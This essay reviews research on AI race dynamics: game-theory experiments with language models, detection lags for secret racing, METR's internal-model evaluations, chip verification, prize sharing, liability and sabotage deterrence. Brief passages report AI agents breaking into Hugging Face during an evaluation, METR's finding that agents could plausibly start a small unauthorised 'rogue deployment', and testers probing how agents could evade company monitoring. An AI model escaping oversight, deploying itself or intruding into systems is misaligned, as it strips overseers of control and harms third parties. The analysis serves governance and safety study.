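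It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested understanding in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. Larger models may understand the game better, but sensible-looking moves aren't evidence that they do.

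### More than two companies

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in races with three, four and five companies.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano: unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as more companies joined. GPT-5.4-nano was much more reckless in the larger races than in its two-company races, but the two-company races were not set up to be comparable with the larger ones.

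Adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies split the same total income each round, however many there are, while each safe company still pays the full cost of its precautions. If five companies are all safe, each loses 0.2 points a round. By the paper's formulas, the risk above which companies do better as a group by all being safe therefore rises from 13% with two companies to about 20% with three and 33% with five. This could make companies more reckless even if they didn't care how many rivals they had.

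In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was in last place and 20% when it was leading, which looks like a fear of falling behind. But when it was instructed to take risks, it chose unsafe development more often when leading. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because unsafe companies move faster and so tend to end up in front. The human data is also hard to interpret for this reason, since players' positions depended on their own earlier choices.

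### One decision with high stakes

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios covering six games. In one scenario, the model advises a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Each scenario has a single round, so neither side can retaliate or build trust.

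Across all the scenarios, models playing against themselves reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. The table shows results for the three most relevant games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

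Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as game theory would predict, cooperating when that could be in its own interest and defecting when it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.5 instead cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. The average level of cooperation in the stag hunt is discouraging, because the hope in many of the theoretical arguments is to turn the AI race into one.

The models' cooperation depended heavily on the story. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested equilibrium about 91% of the time. Most models also cooperated less when the story was kept and the payoffs were added to it. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model has a settled tendency to cooperate or responds to what the scenario makes it think about. GPT-5.1, one of the 15 models tested, also wrote and screened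 the scenarios, although two people who read a sample of 30 mostly agreed on which game each one described.

Cobben and colleagues also told the models about arrangements that might help. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side worked best, improving outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in chicken, the share of games in which both sides crashed rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would give way. A promise of restraint can reassure a rival in a stag hunt, but in chicken it shows the rival that racing is safe. Developers who announce a pause without knowing which game they are in could get either response.

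### Role-playing the race

The richest simulations are also the least controlled. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams usually represent two states and two technology companies working toward radically transformative AI. Each turn, they secretly decide how to spend their research budget and which policies to pursue, and a facilitator decides the outcome. Because all the teams can lose together, even though one can win individually, the game comes closer to a shared terminal failure than the other studies do.

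*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in private. Rival teams frequently reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the fear of losing everything to drive states to attack, and in these games it did drive the people playing those roles to attack.

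Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate. They seldom did so voluntarily, and governments usually had to step in first, for instance by nationalising a company or partnering with one. The facilitators also came to think that states with opposing ideologies often need a guarantee that each will keep its independence, whoever wins the race. This would make losing less frightening, which should make restraint easier in most of the models discussed earlier.

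These are the impressions of three people who helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and some games took place at conferences where concern about AI risk was common. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so a facilitator who expects races to end badly may unintentionally steer them that way. There was no comparison group playing under different rules.

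The games are more useful for showing moves that simpler models leave out. Players could steal a rival's AI instead of building their own, and this was among the most common events. They could also agree to slow down and secretly carry on. The facilitators report that deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow progress and concentrate on safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could not secretly break such an agreement, because each sees the other's speed at every moment.

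## How quickly must cheating be detected?

A developer that secretly breaks an agreement can race until its rivals notice. In an ordinary repeated game, the rivals lose some of their payoffs during the delay but can still punish the cheater afterwards. In a race to build advanced AI, the cheater might use the delay to build a lead that no later response could undo.

The grim-trigger condition for the ordinary game shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the cheat collects T for k rounds before its rival responds, instead of for one. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection if

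**δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

With the payoffs used before, the right-hand side is 2/3. Patient players can tolerate long delays, because δᵏ stays close to 1 when δ does. Suppose each round of undetected cheating also gives the cheat a 10% chance of a decisive lead, after which it collects 5 in every round whatever its rival does. The left-hand side then becomes (0.9δ)ᵏ, so even very patient players can no longer tolerate long delays.

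| Discount factor | Unseen rounds an agreement can tolerate if no lead is decisive | If each unseen round has a 10% chance of giving a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 3 |

The last column never goes above three, however patient the developers are. (The example leaves out the risk of a terminal failure, which would make cheating less attractive.)

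### The longest delay that pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their model of two firms that pace at a safety threshold. Each firm develops its systems internally and deploys them after a fixed lag, L. Until then a system earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to the rival. A firm that starts racing is therefore ahead by (1 − g)L when its rival finds out, L units of time later. The rival then races too, but since both firms are now moving at full speed, the cheat keeps its lead until disaster strikes.

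If the hazard λ is constant, their formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − w) / (r − α + βg + λ) + w / (r − α + β + λ), where w = e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)L)

This is a weighted average of the value of racing forever against a rival that never finds out and the value of racing against a rival that responds at once. A longer lag puts more weight on the first value. Pacing is an equilibrium as long as B(L) is no greater than the value of pacing, which is 0.40 in the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5).

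| Hazard | Racing, never detected | Racing, detected at once | Pacing | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.400 | No lag is short enough |
| 0.6 | 0.476 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.400 | Any lag |

In the first row, the firms would rather race together than pace together, so detection speed makes no difference. In the last row, a firm would not race even if it were sure that nobody would ever find out. Detection speed matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the same cutoffs as in the model without a lag. Within that range, monitoring that is just fast enough at a hazard of 0.9 would be about seven times too slow at 0.6. Developers do not know the hazard, so they cannot tell how fast monitoring must be. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so quick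 detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Nobody has fitted the model to real companies, so these lags are not calibrated to months. On the scale used earlier for illustration, where one unit is ten years, 0.61 would be about six years and 0.09 about ten and a half months. When progress is faster, a cheater can also build a larger hidden lead in the same number of months. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a detection delay that is harmless today could become too long.

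It is also doubtful that undeployed systems are harmless. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, not while working for a customer. If undeployed systems are dangerous, racing in secret puts the cheating developer at risk sooner, which should make cheating less tempting. But its rival could then suffer a terminal failure before learning that anyone had broken the agreement.

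### Noticing that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* is about detecting that a rival has stopped racing, rather than that it has cheated. Both firms start out racing, and each decides when to stop for good. The danger ends only when both have stopped. When one firm stops, the other notices after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger.

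In the paper's main example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. Relative to current profits, racing forever is worth about 1.18 to each firm and stopping together is worth 10. Against a rival that races until it notices, stopping first pays if the average delay is shorter than

(λ − α + β) / (rα) = 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 units of time

With a delay that long, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing before a disaster. The gamble still breaks even, because a safe future is worth so much more than the race. A more dangerous technology makes even longer delays tolerable.

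If detection is slower than this, racing until disaster is one equilibrium, though in others the firms stop. If detection is faster, the firms stop in every equilibrium, but each wants the other to stop first, because whoever stops second ends up ahead. Both may therefore hold out for a while past the point where they should have stopped. The longest they can hold out is roughly proportional to the detection delay.

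Faster news can do harm when each firm also suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If the firms are supposed to stop together on a certain date, each is tempted to keep racing until it sees the other stop, and it loses little by waiting when news arrives quickly. A firm that is considering stopping first, however, wants its rival to notice quickly and follow. The next table shows the combined effect in the same example when each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop.

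| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Willing firms stop at once, or both firms race until disaster |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | Both firms race until disaster |
| Less than 0.56 | Two willing firms may both stop, and no longer race forever for certain |

A moderate improvement in monitoring can thus remove the only good equilibrium, and the prospects improve again only after a much larger one. Even with instant monitoring, the paper's formula gives only an upper limit, of about 30%, on the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever. If each firm sees less than about a 5% chance that the other is willing to stop, they race to disaster however good the monitoring is.

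Those percentages are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a slim chance of stopping it is worth a sacrifice. The result also depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, where firms can change speed freely and are already pacing, detecting cheating sooner never makes pacing harder to sustain. Better monitoring therefore seems more reliably useful for keeping an agreement than for starting one.

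### What outsiders can see inside an AI company

Rivals can test each other's released models, but not the ones that stay inside the company. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that the gap between released and internal models could widen and that some important systems may never be released, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong reason to keep it to itself. Such a system would help its owner without being deployed, which Fudenberg and Koh's model does not allow for. It would make secret racing more rewarding, and rivals who watched only product launches would not see it.

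For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

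The exercise gives an idea of how long detection might take, though nobody designed it to police an agreement. The assessment period ended on 16 March, and METR published its report on 19 May, about nine weeks later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the next exercise for August to October. A company that began racing in secret on 17 March would have had at least four and a half months before these evaluators looked again.

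The terms of access would also have to change. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its unpublished information. It could also have that information removed or anonymized, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies' capabilities or safety. Rivals that had agreed to coordinate their pace would need those comparisons and would have to treat a silent withdrawal as a warning sign.

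Placing evaluators inside companies permanently could shorten the delay in detecting cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to this, since a firm has less to gain from racing if it knows its rival will see any change of pace early. The evaluators let each firm reassure the other, which neither can do by promising.

Short placements have already shown that outside evaluators can be useful inside a company. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But these testers had the companies' help and were looking for ways an AI agent could escape notice. Finding a training run that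 managers want to hide is a different task, because the managers decide which systems, documents and people the evaluator sees.

An evaluator would also need to know what to measure. In the model, capability is a single number that everyone can see once a system is deployed. Real evaluators would have to estimate it from test results, computing power and the pace of research. METR's proposal for future assessments includes measuring how much AI is speeding up a developer's own progress, which is close to what evaluators would need to measure under a pacing agreement.

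### Counting chips

Computing power is easier to check than a company's account of itself, because training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips. In *Part III* of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British research-funding agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how governments could use the chips themselves to verify an agreement. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a second processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could give outsiders proof of what the chip had been doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

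Alongside the hardware, an international body would register chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and inspectors would watch production. Intelligence agencies would look for secret facilities, as they do for nuclear weapons programmes. Two countries that distrusted each other could each supply a processor for the same device, which would shut down if the processors gave different results.

If inspectors took apart one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices. That might deter a state from secretly training a large model. But as Aarne and Petrie point out, one compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, and the inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of picking it.

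They also model when a state would break an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1, and the value of both losing the race and a shared catastrophe at 0. Once one side's cheating comes to light, the other abandons the agreement too. Cheating does not pay as long as

**value of winning × (1 − chance of doom) × first cheat's chance of winning < 1**

The cheat's chance of winning depends on how quickly the other side finds out. It is close to 50% if detection is immediate, and it rises with the length of the head start. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that a race carries a 10% chance of doom. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think it plausible that hardware-based checks would be fast enough to prevent a cheat from gaining such an advantage.

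The conclusion depends heavily on the prize. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the cheat needs only a 56% chance, which even a short head start might provide. The model also makes cheating look less attractive than it probably is, since most states would rather lose to a human rival than to an AI system that nobody controls. (Aarne and Petrie state that cheating never pays if the chance of doom is above 1 divided by the value of winning. Their own inequality gives a different threshold, 1 minus that fraction. If winning is worth four times as much as the agreement, the threshold is therefore 75%, not 25%.)

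Chips that only report on their use would fail differently from chips that enforce the rules. With reporting alone, either side could break the agreement at any time, but the other would soon know. Both would still have all their computing power and could immediately use it for whatever the agreement had forbidden, so a collapse could set off an extremely fast race. Chips that enforce the rules would prevent most cheating. But a state that found a way around the restrictions could build a large lead while its rivals were still bound by them, and a software flaw might let it unlock a great many chips at once.

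A state could also abuse its control over the rules. The chips would need regular updates, and in some versions of the proposal they would lock down unless all participating states approved the next one. A state that had secretly freed its own chips could then withhold approval and disable everyone else's. Letting any single state extend the old rules would prevent this, but a state could then secretly keep looser rules for its own data centres after everyone had agreed on stricter ones.

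### Progress that needs few chips

Monitoring computing power works only if dangerous development needs a lot of it. Such agreements usually limit the number of calculations in a training run, but researchers keep finding ways to achieve more with the same number. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a run below the original limit could eventually become dangerous, and that older chips without the extra processor would pose the same problem. They recommend reviewing the limits regularly. But lower limits would bring many more companies and universities under supervision, and negotiators would have to agree on each change while progress continued.

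A company can also keep to every limit on computing power while its researchers, or its AI systems, work out a better training method. Counting chips would reveal nothing until the company used the method on a large scale, and by then it would have the lead. An evaluator inside the company might notice earlier, but only by learning about the research the company most wants to protect.

### What monitoring can give away

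Such access creates new opportunities for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models, and that attackers had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes that nobody obtained sensitive information either time. But an organisation that knows the secrets of several leading developers is an attractive target, and a leak could let a less careful rival catch up. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to resist close inspection, and a dishonest developer can use the same reason as an excuse.

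Accurate information can intensify a race even if nothing is stolen. In some of the earlier models, developers who learn that they are close together cut more corners, and a leader that learns how far ahead it is may refuse to wait for its rival. An evaluator could limit the damage by reporting only whether each developer had kept to the agreed pace, not how capable its systems were. Rivals would then know less about where they stood, but they would have to trust the evaluator's judgment of who had complied.

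They would also need to decide what to do about reports that might be wrong. In the model with a lag, one observed departure from pacing sets off a race that never ends. If a monthly check wrongly reported cheating 1% of the time, there would be a 70% chance of at least one false alarm within ten years. Real violations may be ambiguous too. Aarne and Petrie mention a state that refuses a particular inspection or privately researches ways around the hardware. They suggest a state caught cheating could regain some trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

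The laboratory players whose choices sometimes went wrong by accident coped by waiting before they punished each other. Developers could also wait and investigate before they respond, but this would add to the detection lag. If a cheat could gain a decisive lead in a few months, there may not be enough time to find out whether an alarm is real.

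## Can shared prizes, liability or threats change the incentives?

Better monitoring doesn't help much if developers would rather race anyway. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, since they don't change the payoffs of the race. Other arrangements would change them, for example by making second place worth more or making it expensive to deploy an unsafe system.

### Sharing the prize

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. They mainly wanted to distribute the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race and finds that it could also make the race safer.

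In that race, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, which measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. Suppose that the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and that every firm values a donated dollar at v times a dollar of its own. The clause then multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τv)

Enmity falls because the firms are competing for a smaller prize, and the loser gets some satisfaction from the donations. The table shows what happens when the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 1 and v is 0.8.

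| Share of the prize given away | Enmity after the clause | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 83% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The leader gains by giving away most of the prize because its chance of having any prize rises from 20% to 100%. The loser gains too. The leader would still gain even if it valued a donated dollar at only 20 cents. The firms gain more when the race is closer and more dangerous, but a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe gains nothing.

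The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so any one of them can block it. If firms sign before anyone knows who is ahead, they would have to pledge the whole windfall to guarantee safety, since the race might turn out to be very close. They can pledge less if they sign later.

The paper concludes that the promise is credible because firms would rarely want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead, but this finding covers only the race itself. A firm that has won has no further reason to pay, and the paper itself accepts that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. If rivals expect the winner not to pay, the clause doesn't reduce enmity.

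In Tan's model, sharing the prize means raising S, the follower's share. The racing threshold is proportional to 1/(1 − 2S), so it doubles when S rises from 0 to 0.25 and grows without limit as S approaches one half. In the next table, as before, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each country loses 100 in a catastrophe.

| Follower's share | Countries race to deploy if AGI is worth more than | Deploying has a positive expected value for the leader if AGI is worth more than |
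|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.45 | 125 | 68.2 |
| 0.5 | They never race | 75 |

Sharing a quarter of the prize moves Tan's "suicide region", where countries race at an expected loss, but doesn't narrow it. The leader keeps less of the prize, so AGI must be worth more for it to break even. The region disappears at a share of 40%, when countries deploy only if AGI is worth more than 62.5. That is also the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile if both countries' losses are counted. If each country lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, eliminating the region would require a share of about 49%.

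These thresholds also depend on the cost of deployment. If that cost were 1 instead of 10, a quarter share would raise the racing threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5, and closing the region would again take a share of about 49%. A country with a finished system may have already spent most of the money, so near the end of a race, anything less than an almost equal split might achieve little. Two countries could divide profits that way, but it is harder to see how they would split military dominance.

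### Making the leader liable

Liability changes the leader's payoff without changing the follower's, so it doesn't cancel out of the decision as a shared catastrophe does. Suppose that a regulator charges whoever deploys first an amount L if the system turns out to be unsafe. In a winner-takes-all race, Tan's deployment threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − π)L) / π

where I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the system is safe. With the numbers above, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, and a liability of 200 raises it to 62.5. Tan recommends the higher figure, twice what each country would lose in a catastrophe, because the leader then takes both countries' losses into account.

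However, nobody could collect the money after a terminal failure. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money before deployment, either with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, a security whose payout depends on a predefined event. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, even if nothing went wrong.

Tan's formula doesn't match this description, because in it the developer pays only if the system fails. Losing a deposit is no extra punishment for a developer that has just lost everything, so a penalty that applies only after a terminal failure deters nobody, even if the regulator already holds the money. A penalty for deploying without a certificate also hurts a developer whose system works, and it can be much smaller. In the example, a penalty of 40 that is certain to apply raises the threshold as much as a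 liability of 200 that has a 20% chance of applying.

Tan argues that liability for failures would still deter developers, because they can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. This is partly right, but the effect shrinks as the share of failures that are terminal grows. If half of all failures were survivable, a liability of 200 would deter as much as a liability of 100 that the developer had to pay after every failure.

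Insurance has the same weakness, because an insurer would never have to pay out after a terminal failure and so has no reason to charge for that risk. Premiums would encourage developers to prevent accidents after which someone could still make a claim. This would help prevent terminal failures only if the same precautions work against both.

Tan concedes that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but says smaller deposits still raise the threshold. A bigger problem is that a developer might choose to forfeit the deposit. Even a guaranteed penalty of 40 would not stop a country that thought AGI was worth 1,000. A government can impose deposits on companies within its borders, but a rival state would have to agree to them. Deposits also require a certifier who can tell whether a system is safe, and developers would have a strong incentive to pressure that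 certifier.

### Paying an intermediary

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an organisation that developers would pay voluntarily, so that no authority above them is needed. It would match companies that could help each other by sharing computing power, data or discoveries, and charge a fee for each deal. Companies rarely make such deals now because it is expensive to find a suitable partner, agree on who owns what, and check that the partner keeps to the deal. The organisation would do this more cheaply and spend the fees on safety research.

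The deals would also speed up the race, so the fee is meant to equal the expected harm from the acceleration. (Economists call such a charge Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou.) The formula is

fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

The first part, λe^(−λτ), is how much a system's chance of being safe falls for each year of safety research lost, when research progresses at rate λ for τ years. D is the loss from a catastrophe. The last part is how many years the deal brings deployment forward, if the deal multiplies the two projects' value by k and that value otherwise grows at rate μ.

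Suppose two projects are worth 20 each and a deal would add 5%, or 2 in total. Their value grows by 30% a year, λ is 0.2, and they have eight years for safety research. By the formula, the deal brings deployment forward by four months. If a catastrophe costs 100, the fee is about 1.35, so both companies gain from the deal. If it costs 1,000, the fee is about 13.5 and they turn the deal down. Rejecting the deal is the right decision, but it leaves the intermediary with no money for safety research. A bigger deal wouldn't help, because the fee rises in proportion to the gain. Kapelko assumes that the gain from cooperating comfortably exceeds any reasonable fee, but it might not cover a fee that reflected the full cost of a terminal failure.

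Once the intermediary has introduced two companies, they could make their next deal without it. Kapelko proposes excluding companies that do this from future deals, which punishes them only if they expect to want many more. The scheme also has to start long before anyone is ready to deploy, because the research fund needs time to grow. When safety research starts from a low base, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed to close the suicide region by only about 30%.

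Research meant to improve safety can also make systems more capable. Kapelko shows that if this leakage exceeds a certain level, the scheme fails however many deals the intermediary arranges. The intermediary would therefore have to measure each project's effect on capabilities before funding it, and Kapelko accepts that some leakage may be unavoidable.

### Threatening sabotage

States could also use threats to make a rival less likely to succeed. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that any major power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly severe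 measures that states could take, from cyberattacks and the corruption of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat alone could deter a project, but a stable standoff would require clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

Under MAIM, a state would act to stop a rival's project before it succeeded, which lowers the payoff from racing alone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that retaliation is not central to MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat to strike back.

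The stag-hunt essay's payoffs can illustrate how a threat of sabotage might deter a country from building superintelligence. With a 5% chance of doom, building it alone is worth 5 to country A and −14 to country B, and both get 0 if neither builds. If successful sabotage leaves A with −2, because of wasted money and other damage, A is better off not building when sabotage has more than about a 71% chance of succeeding. At that level, sabotage raises B's expected payoff by 10, so B has a strong reason to carry out its threat. Unlike a developer that responds to cheating by racing, a country that stops a dangerous project makes itself safer, as long as it doesn't start a war.

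Critics have challenged almost every step of this argument, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several of them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, and separately David Abecassis, argue that sabotage may not punish a country enough to deter it, because a country whose project is sabotaged loses little more than one that stops voluntarily. In the example, if sabotage left A with 0 instead of −2, A would build no matter how likely sabotage was. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined country would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would take each attack as a warning of worse to come. Both effects could make the threat work, but only if the other side is prepared to escalate.

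Detection is another problem. Jason Ross Arnold warns that states can't easily observe each other's progress and that a sudden advance could take them by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that it is already intelligence agencies' job to spy on rivals. They suggest that states treat fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, as the activity to deter. Abecassis thinks such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. It may also be hard to tell when research has become fully autonomous, since a company can hand it over to AI systems gradually, without building anything new.

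They deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threat. But that threat concerns an attack that everyone would notice. A vague threat against secret research leaves more room for one side to strike when the other thinks it has done nothing wrong.

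In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because they doubt that states could retaliate reliably or identify who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM needs neither, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who would be responsible. This answers the objection about attribution, but a state that can't tell who attacked it may blame the wrong country.

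The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to protect important AI projects better, perhaps with the help of AI. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. In the example, if war were as bad as doom (−90), B would not attack when it thought the chance of causing a war was above about 11%. A war would harm A too, so the same risk might discourage A from building, but each side could hope that the other would back down first.

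Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create a risk of war with or without their proposal. Countries with weak AI programmes might prefer a preventive war to certain defeat. They think that discussions about red lines, inspections and gradually escalating responses would make this situation less dangerous. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. However, a project open to sabotage may also be open to theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

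Sabotage can at best delay a project, because developers might eventually need so few chips that they no longer have data centres large enough to target. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only to delay a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Developers could instead agree on rules that bind each of them only if the others are bound too. Matsushima (2023), in *Preventing Global Catastrophes*, studies such conditional commitments with climate change in mind. He argues that countries shouldn't count on tacit cooperation, in which everyone holds back for fear of retaliation, without a formal agreement. He says no theory satisfactorily explains which of a repeated game's many equilibria will occur. Countries have negotiated over the climate for decades and can increasingly check each other's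 emissions, yet they have not spontaneously begun to punish free riders.

Suppose five developers each choose how much safety work to do, from 0 to 1. A unit of work gives every developer a benefit of 1 but takes 3 from the developer that does it. If all five do their full share, each gets 5 − 3 = 2, but any of them could do better by stopping, because it would save 3 and lose only 1. Now suppose each developer announces the most it is willing to do, and all five are committed to the lowest figure, so none has to do more than it offered. A developer that raises the lowest figure by 0.1 gives up 0.3 and gains 0.5, because the other four also do 0.1 more.

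This rule gives everyone a reason to cooperate, but a single holdout reduces everyone's commitment to zero. Matsushima designs a rule under which the others cut their commitments only slightly, though it works best in large groups. A holdout in the example saves 2, so the others must together do at least 2 units less to make holding out unprofitable. That is a cut of about 2% each if there are 99 others, but 50% each if there are four. A handful of AI developers could therefore punish a holdout only by giving up much of the safety they had agreed on.

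Matsushima's basic model also assumes that participants keep their commitments. He suggests that they would because a breach would delay the next round of negotiations. By his formulas, with five developers and a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of just over one round is enough to deter cheating. With a discount factor of 0.5, even ending the negotiations permanently would be barely enough. The threat of a delay would not deter a developer that expects to win the race before the next round.

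Anthropic has said it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is a loose conditional commitment. To make it binding, the developers would need to specify who has to slow down, by how much and what counts as proof. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour international agreements with penalties larger than what developers lose by complying, so that careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage. They note that rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War, but do not estimate how likely such cooperation is on AI.

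### Mergers and joint projects

A merger removes a rival, but how much this helps depends on who merges. In the model from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the chance of disaster without the clause is 83% when there are five teams, enmity and μ (the maximum capability) are both 1, and every team's capability is public. If the leader merges with the runner-up, the third team becomes its closest rival. This doubles the average lead and cuts the risk to 67%, assuming that a merged team is as capable as its better member. Under that assumption, a merger of the two weakest teams doesn't change the risk, but if merging made them much stronger, it could increase the risk by bringing them closer to the leader.

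A joint project that included every developer would end the race. In Tan's example, two countries deciding together would deploy AGI only if it was worth more than 62.5, because they would count both countries' losses and have no rival to beat. They would still accept a 20% chance of catastrophe if the prize was large enough. Pooling their researchers and chips could also bring them to that decision sooner, so the project would need to put some of those resources into safety. The partners would still be racing if they left out even one capable rival, and they would have to agree on who controls the resulting system.

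### What still works near the end

Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race at first and destabilise it later. A leader that can see its rival is years from deployment can take its time. But once the rival sees that the leader is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan proposes prize sharing as the remedy, but by then the rival must already believe that it will get a share.

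The arrangements differ in how well they would hold up under this pressure.

| Arrangement | Before a race is under way | When somebody is close to winning |
|---|---|---|
| Prize sharing | Nobody knows who will win, so all may want protection against losing | A smaller pledge may be enough, but the winner may soon be beyond enforcement |
| Deposits and penalties | Regulators can collect the money and test the certification process | A developer may give up its deposit to win |
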